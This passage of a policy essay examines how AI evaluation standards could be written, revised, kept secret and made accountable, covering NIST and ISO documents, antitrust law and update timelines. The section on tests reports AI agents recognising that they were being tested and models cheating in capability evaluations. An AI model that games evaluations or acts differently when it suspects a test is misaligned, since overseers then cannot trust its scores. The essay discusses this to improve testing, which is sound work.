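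In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) doubt that the EU's coming accuracy standard will settle such limits even for ordinary high-risk systems. They argue that scientists don't agree on acceptable error rates and that European standards bodies tend to avoid hard value judgements.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Evaluators can keep test questions secret so that developers can't train models on them. NIST's new testing programme does this, though according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* it starts by testing models that interpret images and text, not by testing for dangerous capabilities. Secrecy also makes results harder to contest, because a developer that fails can't check the questions for mistakes like the misnamed file.

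Secret questions don't help if the model recognises that it is being tested. In the third joint test, at least seven English transcripts contained signs that the agent knew its surroundings were simulated. One agent created a fake identity, as instructed, and added that people should use "such simulations responsibly and ethically".

If a new model misbehaves less often in tests than the last one, it may be safer or it may be better at spotting a test, and the failure rate alone can't show which. High capability scores don't always show real ability either. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that models have cheated in all the capability evaluations the institute has run.

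More realistic tests would help. Seah and colleagues recommend copying the formats of real websites and tools, partly so that models are less likely to notice the simulation. A standard could also require testers to search transcripts for remarks about being tested and report the results with and without the runs that contain them, though this would miss models that notice the test but don't mention it.

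### What existing documents cover

The AI Act already requires developers of the largest models to use "standardised protocols" for evaluation, but the available documents mostly cover how testers should organise their work.

The best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how a company manages AI, not how its models behave. ISO and IEC have also worked on robustness, meaning how well a system copes with unusual or hostile inputs. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, call the one robustness document Europe had adopted, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, "highly generic". They argue that a robustness test means little unless it specifies which part of the performance must stay stable and against what disturbance. A self-driving car needs protection from people who tamper with road signs, while a program that forecasts epidemics may face no attackers. They propose a general standard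 with more specific ones for each field, and a collection of methods that companies can add to as technology changes.

NIST has done more work on language models than ISO and IEC have. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft guide, AI 800-2, and acknowledges that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". In a companion document on statistics, AI 800-3, NIST used results from 22 language models on three benchmarks to show that a more careful statistical model can often estimate the uncertainty in a score more precisely than current methods do.

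Another draft, announced in NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts it with one-size-fits-all testing. That flexibility suits a hospital choosing software, but two developers following the method could design completely different tests.

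NIST is also writing "zero drafts", which it plans to give to a standards body to turn into consensus standards. The first covers public documentation about models and datasets, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). A second, on testing, exists as an outline, and NIST says the draft will not focus on specific methods.

The NAAIMES guide comes closest to an agreed international method. It tells outside evaluators to define what they are measuring, check AI graders against people and record every change to the procedure. But it leaves out attacks on safeguards, uplift studies, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results, and it refers readers to other sources for problems specific to testing agents. Those are most of the subjects that would matter for a frontier AI law. UK AISI's *International evaluation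 best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network will work on agents next.

AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is a test with fixed prompts and written criteria for acceptable answers. The second joint test used 400 of its prompts. Version 1.0 also grades each chatbot from "Poor" to "Excellent", based largely on how its rate of bad answers compares with that of reference models. These grades are the closest thing to a public pass mark for chatbot safety. But a grade relative to other models shows only whether a chatbot is safer than they are, and all of them might be too dangerous.

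| Document | Status | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published standard, with certificates available | Process: managing AI work |
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Published technical report | Neither; it surveys methods for testing robustness |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | In development when Tamponi and colleagues wrote | Method: expected to add robustness tests and measures |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Public draft; comments closed in March 2026 | Method: running automated benchmarks |
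| NIST AI 800-3 | Published guidance | Method: statistics |
| NIST AI 200-2 (TEVV-Athlon) | Public draft; comments closed in October 2026 | Process: designing one's own tests |
| NIST zero draft on documentation | Public draft; comments closed in September 2026 | Process: what to publish |
| NAAIMES guide | Completed in July 2026; voluntary | Method: automated tests by outside evaluators |
| AILuminate 1.0 | Published benchmark; voluntary | Method, and grades relative to other models |

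### Standardise now or wait?

Developers have complained about the lack of common tests. OpenAI and Anthropic submitted models to the British institute but objected that its methods differed from those of its American counterpart, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. Legislators are also acting before the science is settled. California must publish its criteria for independent verification organisations by May 2027, and officials will have to improvise if no standard exists by then. A first standard would also produce comparable results from many laboratories, which researchers need to write a better one.

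The case for waiting is that a bad test can do more damage once it has legal force. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, says it "remains notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. Matt O'Shaughnessy, who co-wrote it, says in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that organisations tend to do the minimum when they test only to satisfy the law. Testing methods also go out of date quickly. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, describes its *Frontier Capability Assessments* as a snapshot of current practice because the science is advancing so fast.

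The objections to fixing a danger threshold are strong, but they give little reason to delay rules on what a test report must contain. In the first joint test, the teams could explain their different maths scores only because they had kept and shared their code and logs. A standard could already require every report to state the model version, prompts, tools, number of tries, grading rules and known faults. Reports would have to leave some details confidential. In a blog post for the network, Canada's AI institute argues for openness about a test's purpose and method, but would withhold sensitive material such as questions about biological weapons.

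Statistical practices are also ready to be standardized. A standard could forbid testers from counting ten repeats of one prompt as ten independent trials, and require them to report the margin of error and how often the AI grader disagreed with people. These rules would remain useful after today's test questions become too easy for new models. They would make it much harder to present 300 trials without a failure as proof of safety, though they would not fix weaknesses in the test itself.

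Standards for assessors are nearly ready. AEF-1 already covers outside evaluations of companies' systems, though *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* found that it fitted several public projects imperfectly. In September 2026, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter supporting standards under which independent evaluators would control their own reports, disclose conflicts of interest and get the same access as a company's safety staff. Competence is harder to specify than independence, since an assessment may need experts in anything from cybersecurity to mental health. One approach would be to give applicants a model with a hidden flaw to find, much as medical laboratories already prove their competence on samples whose contents they don't know.

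A committee could probably write a usable standard for testing models on a fixed set of hacking puzzles, provided that the standard came with working software and several laboratories had tried it. Standards for attacks on safeguards and for tests of a model's tendency to deceive will probably take longer, because the results of an attack depend heavily on the attacker, and those of a deception test depend heavily on whether the model detects that it is being tested.

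Danger thresholds are not ready to be written into a standard. No agreed method converts a score on a cyberattack or biology test into an expected number of victims, and the joint tests suggest that changing the tasks can move a model from one side of a limit to the other. A government may still have to block a model before scientists agree on a threshold. It would do better to base that decision on several kinds of evidence and publish its reasons than to write a doubtful number into law. To justify a threshold later, researchers would need to compare models' test scores with the harm people do with them after release. They can do this only if developers report incidents and testers keep comparable records.

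## Who should write, revise and answer for AI evaluation standards

Anyone designing a binding AI test can draw on six older systems and two recent sets of AI rules.

| Case | Who writes it | Who votes | Legal device | Public check | Time to revise | Free to read? | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler code | ASME | Volunteer committees | State laws; static reference for reactors | Legislatures; the nuclear regulator's conditions | 2 years, plus about 3 for reactors | Mostly not | Competitors harmed by abuse of the process |
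| Electrical and building codes | NFPA, International Code Council | Members at a meeting (NFPA) | Usually a static reference in state or city law | State and city amendments | 3 years, plus local adoption | Often on screen only | Competitors harmed by abuse of the process |
| Infant products and workplaces | ASTM, ANSI committees | Committee members | Automatic update (infant products); static reference (workplaces) | CPSC's veto; OSHA's rulemaking | 6 months after notice; over 50 years for forklifts | Some, on screen only | People affected, within 60 days (infant products); penalised employers (workplaces) |
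| European product law | CEN, CENELEC, ETSI | Mainly national standards bodies | Presumption of conformity | The Commission's review and citation | 6 years on average | Yes, on request | Parties to national lawsuits that turn on a standard |
| World trade law | Codex, ISO, IEC | Governments or national bodies | Treaty duty | Governments may justify a departure | About 3 years at ISO | Codex yes, ISO and IEC mostly not | Governments only |
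| Power grid and stockbrokers | NERC, FINRA | Industry groups (NERC); the board (FINRA) | Binding rule after agency approval | FERC; the SEC | About 15 months a version at NERC, then 2 to 5 at FERC | Yes | Regulated firms, after appealing to the agency |
| EU AI Act | JTC 21; independent experts for the Code | National standards bodies; nobody for the Code | Presumption of conformity; voluntary code | The Commission's review | 38 months to the first standard; 10 for the Code | Code yes, cited standards on request | As for other European standards |
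| US frontier AI laws and bills | Developers; licensed assessors under the FRONTIER Act | Nobody | Duty to publish and follow a framework | Officials and auditors | Whenever the author chooses | Yes, with redactions | Injured people, though the FRONTIER Act would shield assessors |

In all eight cases, companies that must follow the rules supply much of the expertise, and the rules get their legal force from a legislature, a treaty or an agency. The cases differ most in what officials can do with a text they dislike: the SEC can rewrite it, FERC can send it back, and CPSC can block it only on safety grounds.

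Public control doesn't have to be slow. FERC's reviews took much less time than the drafting, whereas OSHA still hasn't replaced its 1969 forklift standard. Staff and priorities probably explain the difference more than the legal mechanism does.

### Four possible authors

Formal standards bodies such as ISO already have rules on objections and appeals, and world trade law gives their standards weight in other countries. But they are the slowest of the possible authors, their experts mostly depend on employers to pay for their time, and many of these bodies get part of their income from selling copies of their standards.

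A government institute can handle classified information about weapons and has no customers to please, but it has trouble with pay and political independence. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) puts the cost of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, which is more than Congress lets civil servants earn. The president can also now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so Thomas expects any agency's approach to AI to follow the party in power. The director of the US government's own centre for AI standards resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*), and Arvind Raman was named as the successor (Mullick, 2026, *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump's AI safety chief*).

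A company-led body would have the most money and the earliest access to new models, but it would write tests for the companies that fund it. Demis Hassabis tried to offset this conflict of interest in his July plan by having government agencies and national laboratories help write the tests for cyber and biological threats, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since planned a body with no federal supervisor.

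Thomas proposes a board on which independent governors outnumber industry governors by two or three. FINRA's board has 12 public and 10 industry governors. AI developers would elect the industry governors jointly, so that no company owned a seat. A new independent governor would need majority support from both groups. This should produce governors whom the companies respect, but if there were ten industry governors, five of them could keep out a critic.

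Thomas would bind foreign developers to the rules without giving them a vote. National regulators normally do this, but a body built this way would probably fail the openness test the WTO applied in its tuna case.

Dividing the work among competing licensed assessors would limit the damage from one badly designed test. CDT argues that outside assessment can bring a wider range of expertise than a developer's own review. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require assessors to disclose their funding sources and check their own staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. Expert panels could advise officials on whom to license. But developers would still be the assessors' customers, and results from different tests are hard to compare.

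The Cato Institute (2026) describes an arrangement in which independent technical organisations write and regularly update the evaluation standards, and separate accredited evaluators run the tests. Evaluators could then no longer attract clients by offering an easier test, although they could still grade generously.

Whoever writes the tests needs an income that developers can't withdraw. Thomas suggests a compulsory levy on companies that sell computing power, with minimum and maximum rates set by statute. These companies would pass the cost on to everyone who uses AI. The levy would reduce any single developer's influence over the budget but not eliminate it, because Google sells both computing power and models.

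### Votes, seats and employers

A cap on any one interest's share of the votes can be too high to change the outcome. For safety standards, ANSI has traditionally advised that no interest hold more than a third of the committee seats. When steel makers packed the fire association's 1980 meeting to keep plastic conduit out of the electrical code, their 230 recruits made up only 29% of the 784 voters, so a one-third cap would have changed nothing. If all the recruits voted against plastic conduit, a 20% cap would have cut their votes to about 139. Plastic conduit would have won by 390 votes to about 303, instead of losing by four.

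For AI, a cap also needs to define what counts as a single interest. Google and Amazon have both invested in Anthropic, and Thomas warns about voting blocs built on such cross-ownership. A sensible rule would count a company and its major investors as one interest.

None of this works unless people can see who pays each member. The committee writing Europe's AI standards doesn't publish its experts' employers, which is partly why its critics and the European Commission disagree about whether business dominates it. A standards body could publish each member's employer, consulting clients and research funders at almost no cost. But some consultants would refuse to name their clients, and the body would lose their expertise.

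Public-interest members need salaries as well as seats on the committee, because somebody has to run the proposed tests and find their faults. At Thomas's rate, the EU's yearly grant to the consumer group ANEC would pay for about one AI engineer. A levy could pay for several full-time experts chosen by consumer groups, unions and universities, but those experts could still lose every vote. Their objections would have more influence if the committee had to answer them in public.

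### What competition law allows

After the Supreme Court held ASME liable in the *Hydrolevel* case, standards bodies had reason to worry about antitrust suits. Congress reduced the risk with the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004.

The Department of Justice describes its main protections. Courts must judge a standards body's work by the "rule of reason", which weighs the good and bad effects on competition, instead of treating an agreement as automatically illegal. A body that files a notice with the government can also limit its liability to actual damages. If an unfair standard cost a competitor $10 million, the body would owe that amount instead of the usual $30 million.

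The Act protects the organisation but not the companies taking part in it, as the FTC notes, so those companies could still owe triple damages. The Act also covers only bodies with open, balanced, consensus-based procedures and a right of appeal. An authority controlled by three AI developers might not qualify.

A lawsuit filed on 18 September 2026 could show how courts treat coordination on AI safety. Four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They want to represent paying US users of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. They allege that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September urging the industry to slow down together, and that the heads of the other three companies confirmed their agreement the same day. They argue that a slower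 pace would make their subscriptions less valuable.

The plaintiffs will have to prove that public support for an essay amounted to an agreement, which may be difficult. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation. The law generally protects such joint lobbying anyway.

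A shared safety test could run into the same problem. If the members of a company-led body promised not to release any model until it passed, they would be agreeing to delay their products, and safety might not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap, dangerous work. One antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) suggests that this ruling may prevent agencies from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition.

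Amodei asked the government for a "narrow" antitrust waiver covering some safety conversations. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to "commercially aligned companies" writing the rules behind a waiver. OpenAI's top lobbyist didn't think OpenAI needed a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google.

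Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports similar doubts among other officials. Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, suggested existing law could allow cooperation on safety and offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said legitimate safety work needed no exemption because the law didn't prohibit it.

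Most of the experts the Chamber consulted opposed an exemption but welcomed official guidance, and one thought a standards organisation could work within current law. A 2014 government statement that let companies share technical information about cyberattacks is a precedent, but Mondaq points out that it doesn't settle whether they may coordinate release dates or the pace of development.

The Justice Department can also tell companies in advance, through a business review letter, whether it intends to challenge a plan. *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* (Lent and Schwartz, 2026) describes how the department relaunched these letters in July 2026 and withdrew a 1987 letter the next month. Even a letter that stays in force doesn't stop customers or state governments from suing.

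Thomas goes further than most of the experts and proposes a statutory antitrust exception for safety coordination. Until one is enacted, the president could use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, to sponsor a voluntary agreement exempt from antitrust liability.

Companies would face less risk if they agreed only on how to measure a dangerous capability and each decided alone what to do about the score. If the public needs a binding limit or a waiting period, a government agency should impose it.

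### Thirteen generations late

Suppose a committee takes 36 months, the normal limit for an ISO project, to write a cyberattack test. An agency then needs 12 months to put the test into a regulation, and developers get 6 months to comply. If a new generation of models comes out every four months, 13 generations will appear in the 54 months before the test binds anyone.

The committee could keep replacing its tasks until the last day of drafting, which would cut the number to four. But if it started a second edition that day, the new edition would not bind developers until month 90. By then, 13 generations would have come out since the committee chose the first edition's tasks.

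Rules on how to run and report a test age slowly, but the tasks, the tools and the pass mark need a faster route. The times below are assumptions for comparison:

| Way to revise the test | Time until the new test binds | New generations by then | Cost in public control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full drafting and rulemaking | 54 months | 13 | Low, but officials may end up controlling a useless test |
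| Technical annex that a regulator can change | 5 months: 2 to revise, 1 for comments, 2 to approve and comply | 1 | A policy change can pass as a technical one |
| Automatic update unless an agency objects | 9 months: 3 to revise, 6 to wait | 2 | A revision can become law without anyone examining it |
| Emergency change | 1 month | 0 | The public comments afterwards |

With an annex, the statute would set the duty, such as testing every frontier model for cyberattack skills before release, and the regulator would approve the tasks. But new tasks can change how strict a limit is. Suppose the law bans models that complete more than 20% of the tasks, and the regulator keeps three old models for comparison, which complete 12%, 31% and 58% of the current tasks. If they complete 10%, 33% and 57% of the proposed tasks, the limit is about as strict as before, and the regulator could approve the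 new tasks quickly. If they complete 6%, 15% and 30%, the middle model would become legal without anyone voting to relax the limit, so the regulator should send the new tasks through full rulemaking.

The FRONTIER Act requires ordinary rulemaking for every regulation, including the minimum requirements for assessments, so it has no annex that can be updated quickly. It also lets officials raise the computing power threshold that defines a frontier model, but not lower it. If developers learned to build dangerous models with computing power below the threshold, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models.

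An automatic update like the one for infant products would be quick, but courts might object if the agency's silence were the only approval. Thomas proposes that the supervising agency approve every rule and have the power to demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline. If the private body failed to respond adequately, the agency could write its own. Companies would usually prefer to write the rule themselves, so the prospect of the agency doing it should speed up their work. Thomas would also require the agency to give reasons, invite comments on its requests and keep its edits within subjects named in the statute.

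Bremer's *Incorporation by Reference in an Open-Government Age* describes less formal methods that agencies already use when a standard becomes outdated, such as deciding that something outside the standard is equivalent to it. An AI regulator could accept a newer test this way without changing the regulation. But the public would have little say, and developers would mostly ask for tests they expected to pass.

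An expiry date stops developers from relying on an obsolete test, though it doesn't produce a better one any sooner. ISO's quickest type of document can stay in force for six years, or 18 generations of models. A regulator could instead approve each set of tasks for a year. If no replacement is ready by then, developers should still have to test their models and justify their own methods. Otherwise they would benefit from delaying the replacement.

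Emergency powers are the fastest remedy and the easiest to misuse. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. According to Thomas, informal negotiations ended both restrictions. People outside the talks had little chance to judge whether the danger justified the restrictions. A regulator that issues an emergency rule should publish its reasons, and the rule should expire after perhaps 90 days unless the regulator has completed the normal process.

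### Who answers for a weak test

Anyone an AI test binds or protects should be able to read the method for free, as the EU's top court has required for harmonised standards. A regulator could post the method on its own website, and a levy would fund the standards body so that it didn't have to sell copies. Printing every standard in the law itself would be cumbersome. Bremer cites an informal official estimate that the US Code of Federal Regulations would be six or seven times as long if it included everything it incorporates by reference.

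Public comment is a weak check if nobody has the time or knowledge to take part, as with CPSC's latest bath-seat revision. Paying public-interest experts to take part would help. The standards body should also publish its reasons for rejecting any serious objection, such as evidence that a hacking task is too easy. The regulator could then check those reasons before approving the test.

Judges can't easily decide whether 40 hacking tasks are enough, but they can check whether the regulator considered evidence that 40 were too few. Under Thomas's plan, a developer could appeal to the private body's board, then to the agency and finally to a federal court. American courts generally require anyone who sues to show an injury. A developer can do this easily, but someone who thinks the test is too lenient may have no injury to show until a disaster happens. Lawsuits could therefore make tests more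 lenient. To counter this, a statute could let anyone ask the regulator to tighten a test and require the regulator to give a reasoned answer within 90 days.

Elected politicians should be able to overrule the regulator too. Under the Congressional Review Act, a simple majority in each house of Congress can cancel a recent agency rule, although the president can veto the decision. The Act would cover a test adopted by an agency but not one that companies adopted privately. Cancelling a rule also prevents the agency from issuing one that is "substantially the same" without a new law, so Congress could block a corrected test when it only meant to remove one bad feature.

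Suing the standards body could compensate victims of a disaster, but the damages would bankrupt almost any organisation that writes tests. American courts have generally protected FINRA from damages claims over its regulatory work. The FRONTIER Act would give assessors similar protection in most cases. A narrower law could protect a standards body that made an honest mistake in a published method, but not one that hid a conflict of interest or ignored a fault it knew about. A body that learned a misnamed file was making models fail a task would then have a strong reason to fix the file name.

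### Secret questions and public law

Developers can train their models to pass published hacking tasks, and publishing some questions about viruses could help a person make a weapon. But people can't follow or criticise a legal requirement they aren't allowed to read.

Exam boards have a milder version of this problem. They publish the syllabus and how they award marks but keep the questions secret until the day of the exam. An AI regulator could divide its test in much the same way:

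| Part of the test | Who may read it |
|---|---|
| What the test measures, how to choose tasks, the tools, the number of attempts, the grading rules, the limit and some sample tasks | Everyone, from the day the regulator proposes them |
| Tasks in current use and their answers | The regulator, the testing laboratories and outside reviewers |
| Old hacking tasks | Everyone, once the regulator has replaced them |
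| Tasks that could help somebody make a weapon | Only reviewers with security clearance |

Publishing the method but keeping the tasks secret works only if the method determines how hard the test is. To check, the regulator could ask two teams to write separate sets of tasks from the method alone, then try both sets on the same models. If the scores were far apart, part of the rule would be hidden in the secret tasks, which are supposed to be only examples of the published rule.

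Today's methods might well fail this check. In the third joint test, the same model scored very differently on the two collections of hacking tasks, although nobody had designed the collections to match. Until a method passes, a regulator could examine a model more closely because of a bad score on secret tasks, but shouldn't ban it on that score alone.

A developer whose model fails also needs a fair way to contest the result. The regulator could show the developer the records of the model's attempts, then retire the tasks those records reveal. A second laboratory could rerun any disputed task. If the case reached court, the judge could examine the remaining tasks in private, with an independent expert to argue the developer's side. Replacing retired tasks after every challenge would be expensive, and the regulator would need a large reserve of them.

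Foreign developers would have the hardest time. Thomas points out that foreign nationals can't get the security clearances needed for sensitive cyber and biological tests. A foreign company could therefore lose access to the American market because of test questions that neither it nor its government had seen. For the long run, Thomas favours a proposal in Google's policy paper that each country test its own companies' models and accept the others' approvals. This would require countries to trust one another's tests, including the secret parts.

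The FRONTIER Act addresses secrecy in assessors' reports but not in the tests themselves. It calls for a secure way to submit sensitive reports and would let officials set standards for justifying redactions. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports. A law on secret tests could give them similar access to the tests, so that one federal office would not be the only public body able to spot a weak test. But each additional reader would increase the risk of a leak.
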